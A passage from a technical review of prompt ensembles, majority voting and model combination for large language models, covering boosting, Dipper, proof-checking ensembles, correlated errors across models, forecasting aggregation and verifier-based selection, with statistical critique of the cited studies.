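In *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did give the single prompt as many samples as the ensemble. Their method borrows from boosting, a machine learning technique that builds a group of models one at a time, each trained with a focus on what the earlier ones got wrong.

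The method starts with one prompt that contains a few solved problems. The model answers each of 50 to 300 training questions ten times, and the software picks eight questions that the model answered correctly at least once but rarely. These become the examples in the next prompt, with the model's own reasoning from correct attempts as the worked solutions. After ten rounds there are ten prompts. The model then answers each new question ten times with each prompt, and the final answer is chosen by an unweighted vote over the hundred answers.

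The table shows Codex's accuracy in percent. Codex is a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and the last two columns show results on a sample of MMLU exam questions and a sample of competition math problems.

| Source of the 100 votes | AQuA | GSM8K | MMLU | Competition maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One standard prompt | 57.0 | 81.0 | 70.2 | 36.8 |
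| Ten prompts with random examples | 61.3 | 83.2 | 70.4 | 36.5 |
| Ten boosted prompts | 63.4 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 38.7 |
| One prompt with long worked examples | 60.7 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 40.4 |

Boosting scored higher than the standard prompt on all four benchmarks. Compared with a single prompt whose examples had been chosen for their long reasoning, it scored 2.7 points higher on AQuA, 1.7 points lower on competition mathematics and about the same on the other two. That single prompt needed more labelled data or manual work to construct, so boosting may still be the easier way to reach the same accuracy.

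The benefit of boosting depended heavily on the starting prompt. When Pitis and colleagues started from the prompt with long worked examples, boosting changed the four scores by +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.4 points. When they started from a nonsense prompt, it raised the GSM8K score from 70.3% to 79.7%. Boosting therefore mostly made up for a poor prompt, and it helped little when the prompt was already good.

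### Choosing a varied set

A third method generates far more prompts than it needs and then picks a few. Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, had GPT-4o write 200 reasoning instructions, such as "Think Like a Lawyer" and "Use Analogies". They scored each one's accuracy on 20 questions and turned its text into a vector of length one that represents its meaning. The software starts with the most accurate prompt and keeps adding whichever one most increases

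log det(RRᵀ) + α × (sum of the prompts' accuracies)

The rows of R are the vectors of the chosen prompts. For two prompts, the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so near-paraphrases with c = 0.9 give 0.19 and more distant prompts with c = 0.5 give 0.75. The setting α determines how much accuracy counts relative to variety.

Variety in the text is only a proxy for variety in the errors, and apparently a weak one. When α was zero, so that the measure counted only variety, its rank correlation with the ensemble's accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 0.18. The correlation rose as α gave more weight to accuracy. The accuracies are rough, since an estimate from 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true accuracy is near one half.

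Dipper still beat repeated sampling in most of the tests. With nine votes on MATH, Dipper scored 49.3% and repeated sampling 45.4% using Qwen3-0.6B, and 54.5% and 51.7% using Qwen3-1.7B. Both models are very small. On a word-sorting task with Llama-3.1-8B, nine randomly chosen prompts scored 40.5%, repeated sampling with nine votes scored 46.0%, and nine prompts selected by Dipper scored 50.0%. But with only three votes on that task, Dipper scored 38.8% and repeated sampling 42.1%. A stricter test would have compared Dipper with nine samples from the most accurate of the 200 prompts.

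### A win over the best single prompt

The clearest success against that stricter baseline is in judging mathematical proofs. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked models whether proofs of olympiad-level problems were correct. Their ensemble makes 12 calls, five with one general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. The specialised prompts ask for checks such as examining every use of a theorem or comparing what the proof proves with what the problem asked. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

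For comparison, the researchers ran the best single prompt 12 times, then chose the threshold that worked best for it. The mixed ensemble was more accurate on average across three sets of proofs, with both Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B, and its verdicts changed less when they repeated the whole procedure. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt.

Naik and colleagues attribute the steadier verdicts to less correlated votes, but differences in acceptance rate between prompts are a simpler explanation and are enough to account for them. Suppose the calls are independent and accept a certain proof 65% of the time on average. With 12 identical prompts, the number of acceptances has a variance of 12 × 0.65 × 0.35, or 2.73. If the acceptance rate is instead 95% for half the prompts and 35% for the other half, the average is the same but the variance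 is only 1.65, so the count crosses the threshold less often by chance.

Diversity may not explain all of the gain in accuracy. Claude Code, a programming agent, refined the ensemble's prompts and threshold over 30 rounds on 200 labelled proofs, and the researchers chose the final version using 400 more. They don't describe a similar search for the single prompt. The researchers tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, but the ensemble also helped another model. On one set of proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs) from 75.5% with a single call to 85.2%.

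*ELPO* (2025) also reports that a weighted vote over several optimised prompts consistently beats single-prompt baselines. Such a comparison isolates the value of different wordings only if the single prompt gets the same total number of model calls.

### Mixed strategies at AIMO 3

Mixing prompts has had no detectable benefit on hard mathematics problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested it in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems, whole-number answers, and a five-hour limit on one graphics processor. The main model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each problem at a temperature of 1.0 and could run Python code. If four attempts agreed, the system stopped the others. The final vote gave somewhat more weight to attempts in which the model's token predictions were more certain.

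The original prompt told the model to explore several approaches, plan, solve the problem and verify the answer. One alternative told it to start with small cases, another to work backwards from the constraints on the answer, and a third to classify the problem and apply a standard technique. Nitarach also tried prompts that told the model to start by writing code or setting up equations.

| Eight attempts per problem | Problems solved |
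| --- | --- |
| 8 original | 39.3 on average |
| 5 original, 1 of each alternative | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 37 |
| 8 backwards | 39 |
| 8 classify | 36 |
| 8 code first | 41, 38 and 34 |
| 8 equations first | 39 |
| 8 original, temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| 2 of each, temperature 0.5 | 36 |

Nitarach gives the average for the original prompt as 39.3 over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a range from 34 to 42. The submission log contains only 18 runs of that prompt. The other three scores are 40, 40 and 38, the same as the scores of the three mixes, so the list probably includes them by mistake. The average is 39.3 with or without them.

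Nitarach concludes that more diversity means worse performance, but the runs are too few to show this. The three mixes at the usual temperature average 39.3, the same as the original prompt. Two score above that average, and the lowest, at 38, is less than one standard deviation below it, which is normal for a single run. If the three mixes are treated as one group, the 18 logged runs give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of mixing that runs from about 2.3 problems worse to 2.3 problems better. Detecting a true difference of one problem would usually take nearly 50 runs of each set-up, more than the 42 submissions Nitarach made in total.

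Mixing prompts should help most at a low temperature, where repeated attempts differ less, so Nitarach treats the runs at temperature 0.5 as the critical test. But each setup was run only once at that temperature, and two runs of the same system would fairly often differ by two or more problems. The evidence that the alternative prompts are weaker when used alone is slightly better. Their seven runs average 37.7, and an average that low would occur by chance about 8% of the time if they were as good as the original.

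Changing the model had a much clearer effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs with eight attempts per problem, and its gap from the larger model is far too large to be chance. A run with 32 attempts scored only 26, because the time limit left less time for each attempt. For an entrant with fixed hardware, choosing the stronger model mattered much more than any prompt change Nitarach tried.

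### A correlation estimate that is always negative

Nitarach explains the lack of improvement by saying that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, which would leave nothing for different prompts to fix. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts at the same problem. If v of N attempts are right and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

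The first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right. Since v = Np̂, it equals p̂(Np̂ − 1)/(N − 1), so the numerator becomes

p̂ × [(Np̂ − 1) − (N − 1)p̂] / (N − 1) = −p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1)

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) leaves

ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1)

The number of right answers cancels out, so whenever at least one attempt is right and at least one is wrong, the estimate depends only on the number of attempts. It is −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for 16, which are the values Nitarach reports. All 19 estimates were negative because the formula can only give negative values. If the eight attempts were really four answers, each copied once, the formula would still give −0.143.

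This happens because p̂ comes from the same attempts as the pairs. If five of eight answers are right, picking one right answer leaves four right answers among the remaining seven, so a second right answer is always less likely than the first. Nitarach recognised that the calculation forces a value of −0.5 for three attempts but treated the values for larger N as measurements.

Even a correct estimate would not have shown whether varying the prompt helps, because independent samples can still favour the same wrong answer. Another prompt helps if it makes the right answer more common on the problems where the original prompt's vote fails. Checking this requires the answers to each problem under each prompt, but the competition returned only total scores.

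### Which standards have prompt ensembles met?

Prompt ensembles usually beat the average prompt, which is the lowest of the three standards for overcoming the limits of prompt engineering. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a vote over seven different prompts scored 57.3% on MATH, while votes that each used only one of the prompts averaged 56.6%. A plain vote doesn't always beat the average prompt, however. Arora and colleagues took ten public prompts for each of four tasks and had T0, a model trained to follow such prompts, answer them. The vote beat the average prompt by 3.6 points overall, but this included a gain of 15 points on one task and a loss of 4 points on another. Weighting the votes removed that loss.

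Ensembles have had mixed results against the best known prompt with the same number of calls. The ensemble for judging proofs did better, boosting roughly tied with a carefully chosen prompt, and the AIMO 3 results are consistent with either a small gain or a small loss. An ensemble seems more likely to beat the best prompt when its prompts lead to different errors. The seven specialised proof checks looked for different kinds of mistake, whereas asking for the same solution in several styles gives less reason to expect different errors.

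The most ambitious standard is to produce answers that no single prompt produces reliably. Different wordings can help a great deal with this, but mostly by making it more likely that the samples include a right answer before the vote. Suppose one wording never solves a problem and another solves it 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know which is which. With 50 samples from each, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But only about 5% of all the samples are right, so a vote will probably choose a wrong answer.

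In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 100 solutions to each of a set of programming tasks. Adding varied problem-solving instructions raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%. Adding different roles raised it only to 82.6%, and adding irrelevant text lowered it slightly. In another test, hints about the question helped, while unrelated ideas and exact repetition of the question did not. They also found, in theory and in experiments, that the benefit of varied prompts can disappear under majority voting.

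Naik and colleagues saw a similar gap before they built their voting ensemble. Together, twelve error-finding prompts identified 137 of the 140 flawed proofs in a test set for the right reason, while the strictest prompt alone identified 108. But these prompts also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37% for one prompt, so a system that rejected any proof flagged by even one prompt would have been of little use.

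## Errors that all copies share

When a model makes the same mistake however the prompt is worded, a user can try another model or have several models vote. This helps less than it would if the models made mistakes independently, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

### Where shared errors come from

Every copy of a model has the same false beliefs from training. Different models can also share false beliefs because their developers train them on much of the same text and with similar objectives. Training to predict text rewards a model for repeating misconceptions common in that text, and later training on people's ratings can reward answers that merely sound right.

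Other shared errors have more mundane causes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and examined the ten that the fewest models got right. Two of the ten depended on a government resolution that wasn't in the prompt, and one on a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data. In two others, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more concrete one. One question had an option misprinted as "thirty percent (10%)".

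Models also share habits that have nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed several models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. There is no right answer, yet some pairs of models matched more often than chance would explain. The measure was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

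The expected agreement accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so two models that both often pick B don't get a high κ for that alone. Some pairs still reached about 0.35, so they must have reacted to particular strings in similar ways. One guess is that a capital B in the string makes both more likely to answer B. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to biases built into the models. The test shows that models can agree without sharing any facts, but it can't tell whether the shared habit comes from architecture or training text, since models could learn it from either. The habit should matter much less when the question gives a reason to prefer one answer.

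A preference for options in certain positions is probably the easiest shared cause of error to remove. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer often changed. If each copy gets the options in a different order, a preference for one letter spreads votes over several answers instead of concentrating them on one.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

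Pairs of models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models. Among the 71 models, a shared developer added about 2 percentage points of agreement, while each model that was one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 5. Among the 349 models, a shared developer added about 7 points, compared with about 1 for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. It tested 130 models, comparing only those from different developers and using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that the later stages of training contribute to it.

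Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree on more than a third of their errors. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and good models agree on those questions because they are right. As models improve, such questions may make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

Even so, models that get the same question wrong often choose different wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread about evenly between 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, and 100%.

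Choosing models from different families (Llama and Qwen, for instance) reduces the correlation between their errors, but this doesn't do much to stop them from being wrong together. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20%. Lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured a drop in correlation of the same size when 15 open models were paired across families instead of within them. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method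 of reading the models' verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods took the verdicts from the models' internal states, so the figures for written answers may differ.

### Five voting rules with nothing to check the answers

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also ran the broadest test of whether voting makes models more truthful when no verifier is available. They used five open models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and four sets of two-answer questions:

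- 35 yes-or-no questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert knowledge
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 common-sense questions from Com2Sense, which ask whether a scenario makes sense
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended

Each setting used 25 samples per question from each model, at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The samples from all five models were also pooled, giving 125 votes per question.

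They compared five rules. The first was a plain majority vote. The second took the answer from the sample that stated the highest confidence, and the third weighted each vote by its stated confidence. For the other two, the model predicted, in a further request, what percentage of language models would give each answer, and one of these rules weighted votes by that predicted popularity.

The last rule, called "surprisingly popular", chooses the answer that gets more votes than voters predicted. The standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of others to agree, while the 20% who know better expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or 92%. Yes gets only 80%, so the rule picks no. The rule works when a minority knows the answer and knows that most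 people don't.

The table shows accuracy in percent at a temperature of 1.0, first for an average single sample and then for a majority vote over 25 samples.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
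| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

None of the other four rules did consistently better, and pooling the models didn't help either. For example, weighting by predicted popularity raised Gemma's accuracy on BoolQ to 69.9% but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on forecasting to 41.0%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a vote's accuracy is about 8 to 10 points, so the results rule out large, dependable gains but not gains of two or three points.

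The losses on Com2Sense seem more likely to come from a difference in how the software scored votes and single samples than from voting itself, because they don't fit another of the paper's results. A vote can score 23 points below a single sample only if, on many questions, the right answer gets about 40% of the samples and usually loses. On questions that close, the majority would often change when the researchers repeated the sampling at the other temperature. By a rough calculation, the three models with losses should have shown at least 30 such changes, but the paper's figure of 1.5% implies about six across all four models.

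On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy far below 50% is partly a result of how the test was made. Its creators tried candidate questions on leading models and discarded those the models answered correctly. Among yes-or-no questions, this keeps the ones where models lean towards the wrong answer. The five open models weren't used for the filtering, so their low scores show that errors carry over from model to model, but not how common such errors are among ordinary questions.

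Wrong answer keys may also contribute. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the same exam and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Filtering makes wrong keys more likely, because a question with a wrong key passes the filter when the models answer it correctly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also report that reversing the "surprisingly popular" rule gives 80% accuracy on this exam, but reversing almost any rule would give a similar result where models are right only about a fifth of the time.

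### Why voting still works in mathematics

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that aggregation succeeds in mathematics because verifiers can filter out wrong answers. That describes selection from many candidates, but majority voting uses no verifier, and it raised PaLM's score on school mathematics by almost 18 points. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' own data, with 200 samples for each of 128 problems, the most common answer to MATH problems was right between 74% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

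A better explanation is that wrong answers often differ from one another, so the right one can win the vote without a majority. On AIME problems where the vote failed, the most common wrong answer made up 20–63% of the wrong samples. On the easier MATH problems, it made up 65–87%.

Two-answer questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for voting, because all the wrong votes have to go to the same answer. The lack of any gain on them is therefore weak evidence about questions with many possible answers. The paper treats them as the most favourable setting because their votes are easy to count. Its results do support its narrower conclusion that agreement doesn't show whether a unanimous answer is right or wrong.

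### A ceiling set by joint failure

If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no rule that picks one of their answers can get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions β, so the accuracy of any vote, or any other selection rule, is at most

1 − β

Such a rule can outperform the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus β. A rule that merges answers into a new one can in principle exceed this limit.

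People who combine models often look at the correlation between pairs of models instead. That can't reveal β once there are three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C face four equally common kinds of question, and compare two possible patterns of errors:

| Kind of question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
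| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half of the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as independent errors would give, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But in pattern 1 the three models never all fail on the same question, so the ceiling is 100%. The ceiling drops to 75% in pattern 2 because all three fail together on a quarter of the questions.

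The example also shows that a high ceiling doesn't guarantee that voting works. If each question has two possible answers, a majority vote in pattern 1 is right only on the first kind of question, or 25% of the time, which is worse than any single model. In pattern 2 it is right 75% of the time, which is its ceiling.

Chen measured β on 67 models from 21 developers, though some tasks used fewer of them.

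| Task | Models | Questions | Best model | Ceiling | All models wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

On MATH-500, a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.1% of the problems. Chen takes the gap between the predicted and observed rates as evidence of a common cause of failure that pairwise correlations do not capture.

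The 5.2%, or 17 problems, is hard to believe as a measure of what these models can do. In Loo's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with a single sample, and Chen's pool includes much newer models, such as GPT-5.5. Chen used only part of the benchmark, but that can't easily explain a best score of 83.6%. Limits on answer length, or a grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, are more likely causes. Chen had already regraded everything once, after an earlier grader misjudged long answers. A grading fault that affects every model on the same problem would produce the kind of joint failure that pairwise correlations underestimate. The ceiling itself is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on these measurements.

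The 100% ceiling on GPQA is also misleading. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance of them all missing a question would be about one in three million. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. β is therefore a very poor measure of whether any model knows the answer when a question has few options.

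Getting close to the ceiling also requires working out which model is right on each question. Chen tested several routers, programs meant to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. The best router closed about 9% of that gap, which could be chance, and the others matched the best single model or did worse.

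### Votes among unequal models

In Manrique and colleagues' legal test, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Of the models that missed a question, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes.

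The 15 models averaged 74.6%, so the vote beat the average model by almost ten points. It also beat 11 of the 15 models individually, but it lost to the four strongest, at least partly because the weakest models, which scored below 60%, had equal votes. The vote would still have been a good choice for someone who couldn't tell which model was best. Finding the best model, like finding the best prompt, requires testing on questions with known answers.

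The 98.4% figure doesn't show that the models collectively knew the law, because at least one of fifteen models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

Chen found similar results for smaller groups. For every possible trio of the 15 models, Chen compared a majority vote with the trio's best member. The vote was worse by an average of 10 points on the harder questions and 2 points on the easier ones. But when the models had similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points on the harder questions. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

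So different models are worth combining if they are about equally good and fail on different questions. The difficulty is finding such models without testing every combination. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that needs no questions with known answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of responses through a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and C(xy) the size of both responses compressed together, the distance between them is

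[C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two responses that share phrases or structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Length and common characters also affect the distance, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the characters of each response, measured the distance again, and removed the part of the original distance that they could predict from the shuffled versions.

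They then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and took the 200 most diverse. On ten benchmarks, a group gave an answer only when at least three of its models agreed. Per 100 questions, the diverse groups gave 72.4 right answers and 11.4 wrong ones, compared with 71.6 right and 12.7 wrong for randomly chosen groups of similar ability. Diversity in the meaning of the responses removed fewer errors than diversity in their structure.

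One fewer wrong answer in ten is a small but real improvement, and it requires no extra model calls once someone has measured the diversity. But the comparison was with other groups of five, so it doesn't show that a diverse group beats the strongest model. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, are already quite similar.

### Forecasting

Forecasts suit aggregation better than yes-or-no answers do, because they can be averaged as probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For several forecasts p_i with mean p̄,

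average of (p_i − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (p_i − p̄)²

The last term can't be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average. If three forecasts for an event that happens are 90%, 60% and 60%, their average score is 0.11 and their mean, 70%, scores 0.09. This is true however correlated the errors are, but averaging doesn't remove any error the forecasts share.

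The best-known early result is *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), which combined the forecasts of twelve models without letting them search for news. On 31 questions from a forecasting tournament, the models' median forecast was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, the models could have been noticeably worse without the study detecting it.

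Later work confirms that combining forecasts helps, but doesn't consistently show models matching human crowds. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean or median of ten forecasts did much better than one forecast chosen at random. After a statistical adjustment, the system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the mean of four models scored 0.219 and the median 0.215, about the same as the best single model at 0.217. The price in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, scored better, at 0.176, and combining it with the models' forecasts made the score slightly worse.

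*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reports a much less favourable result without search. Fifteen models gave probabilities for 94 questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.313, worse than always answering 50%, and did not distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. The stronger models had appeared much more accurate on older questions, partly because their training data contained some of the outcomes.

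Douven also fitted a weighted combination of the models on 160 older questions, which reduced the score on the new ones to 0.241. Most of that improvement probably comes from being less confident, since always answering 50% would have reduced the score to 0.25. The simplest useful formula that Douven found supports this explanation. It converts the difference between two models' forecasts into a probability that is always between 27% and 73%, and it scored 0.243. The weighted combination did rank likely events above unlikely ones somewhat better than chance, so the forecasts contained some information, but not much.

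This helps explain why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' forecasting results were at chance. Single samples from their models were right about 50% of the time on these questions, so voting had little accuracy to amplify. Voting on yes or no also discards the difference between a 55% forecast and a 95% one, which an average would keep. The lack of search can't fully explain the contrast with the 2024 study, whose models had no search either. That study used different models and questions, and scored probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

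Models can still improve on a good outside forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested this on 4,974 questions, using a score where lower is better. An optimised combination of models scored 0.087, which beat the best single model (0.095) but not the outside forecast (0.076). A method that combined the models with the outside forecast, and adjusted how much to rely on the models for each question, scored 0.073.

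## Judges, checkers and merged answers

A majority vote counts only the final answer from each sample. It ignores the reasoning and any signs of confidence, and it does not test the answers. Methods that use this information or run tests can find a correct answer that was outvoted, but they can also reject the majority answer when it is right.

*Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) measures both effects. Recovery is a method's accuracy on questions where the vote is wrong although at least one candidate answer is right. Retention is its accuracy on questions where the vote is right. Let V be the share of questions that the vote gets right, and R the share that it gets wrong despite having a right candidate. A method that picks one of the candidates then beats the vote if

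R × recovery > V × (1 − retention)

In the MATH-500 data that Bay and Yearick analysed, V was 45% and R was 43%, so a method with 50% recovery would beat the vote even if it lost nearly half of the vote's right answers. For Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, V was 97% and R was 3%, so a method with the same recovery would gain nothing overall if it lost one in 65 of the vote's right answers.

### Weighting the votes

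A weighted vote gives each sample i a weight w_i and returns the answer with the highest total:

score(a) = Σ w_i, summed over the samples that give answer a

If the user knows each voter's accuracy p_i, the classic choice, which *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) tests, is

w_i = log[p_i / (1 − p_i)]

Suppose three voters independently answer a question with two possible answers, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. Weighting each vote by the log-odds that the voter is right gives weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best voter outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a plain majority vote.

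Samples from one prompt have no such differences in accuracy, because each has the same chance of being right on a given question, so the weights have to come from the samples themselves. One example is the probability the model assigned to its answer. Althoubi tried six kinds of signal as weights, including token probabilities, reasoning length and the number of hedging words, plus a fitted combination of all six. Testing these seven weightings on eight model set-ups and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a plain vote, each using eight samples per question. No weighting was significantly better than the plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 14.

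The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain on MATH-500, the largest benchmark, was 0.15 percentage points. With so few changed answers, the tests could easily have missed a small gain. A signal can also reverse its meaning, as with Qwen3-8B, where the fitted combination counted a high probability for the answer token in an answer's favor with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on.

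A more elaborate scheme did beat a plain vote on MMLU-Pro, by a small but clear 1.5 points. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) divided 128 samples per question into groups. The more a group's samples agreed, the more weight the group kept for its own answer, and it passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. The scheme used 16 times as many samples as Althoubi's test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

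Weighting votes is more clearly useful when the answers come from different models. On AIME 2025, Komiyama and colleagues estimated that a vote over unlimited answers would score 93.3% with a weighted mix of GPT-OSS-20B and a weaker Nemotron model, compared with 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B alone, a gain of one problem out of 30. A weaker model can help if it favours the right answer on a problem where the stronger model slightly favours a wrong one.

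### Checking answers instead of counting them

With a perfect verifier, a correct answer doesn't need the most votes to be chosen. Even if only one sample in a thousand is right, the software can test them all and return the one that passes, so accuracy equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested repeated sampling on mathematics and programming tasks. Coverage kept rising as they drew thousands of samples, while the accuracy of majority votes and learned scorers levelled off after several hundred.

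The same principle now applies to research mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof. A majority vote would not have helped, because separate attempts at a long proof almost never match and only one has to be valid.

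The agents in such a system may divide up the work and build on each other's partial results, so they aren't independent voters or samples. The usual formula for coverage, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, therefore doesn't describe their chance of success, and their success doesn't show what 10,000 isolated copies with the same prompt would have achieved.

Even an exact checker verifies only what it tests. A proof checker establishes that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the statement expresses the problem they care about. A program can pass every test in a suite and still fail on a case the suite omits.

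### When the checker makes mistakes

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and a checker accepts right answers at a rate t and wrong ones at a rate f. If the software returns the first answer that the checker accepts, the probability that it is right is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

Suppose each sample has a 0.1% chance of being right (p = 0.001) and the checker accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. If it accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, this rises to 91%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some answer passes, but doesn't change these percentages.

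Best-of-N selection can actually get worse with more samples, because it returns the highest-scoring answer instead of the first acceptable one. Suppose 30% of samples are right, and the scorer ranks them above nearly all wrong answers. However, one sample in a thousand is a wrong answer that the scorer rates above everything else. Best-of-N is then right if the pool contains a right answer and none of these overrated ones, which has probability

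0.999ᴺ − 0.699ᴺ

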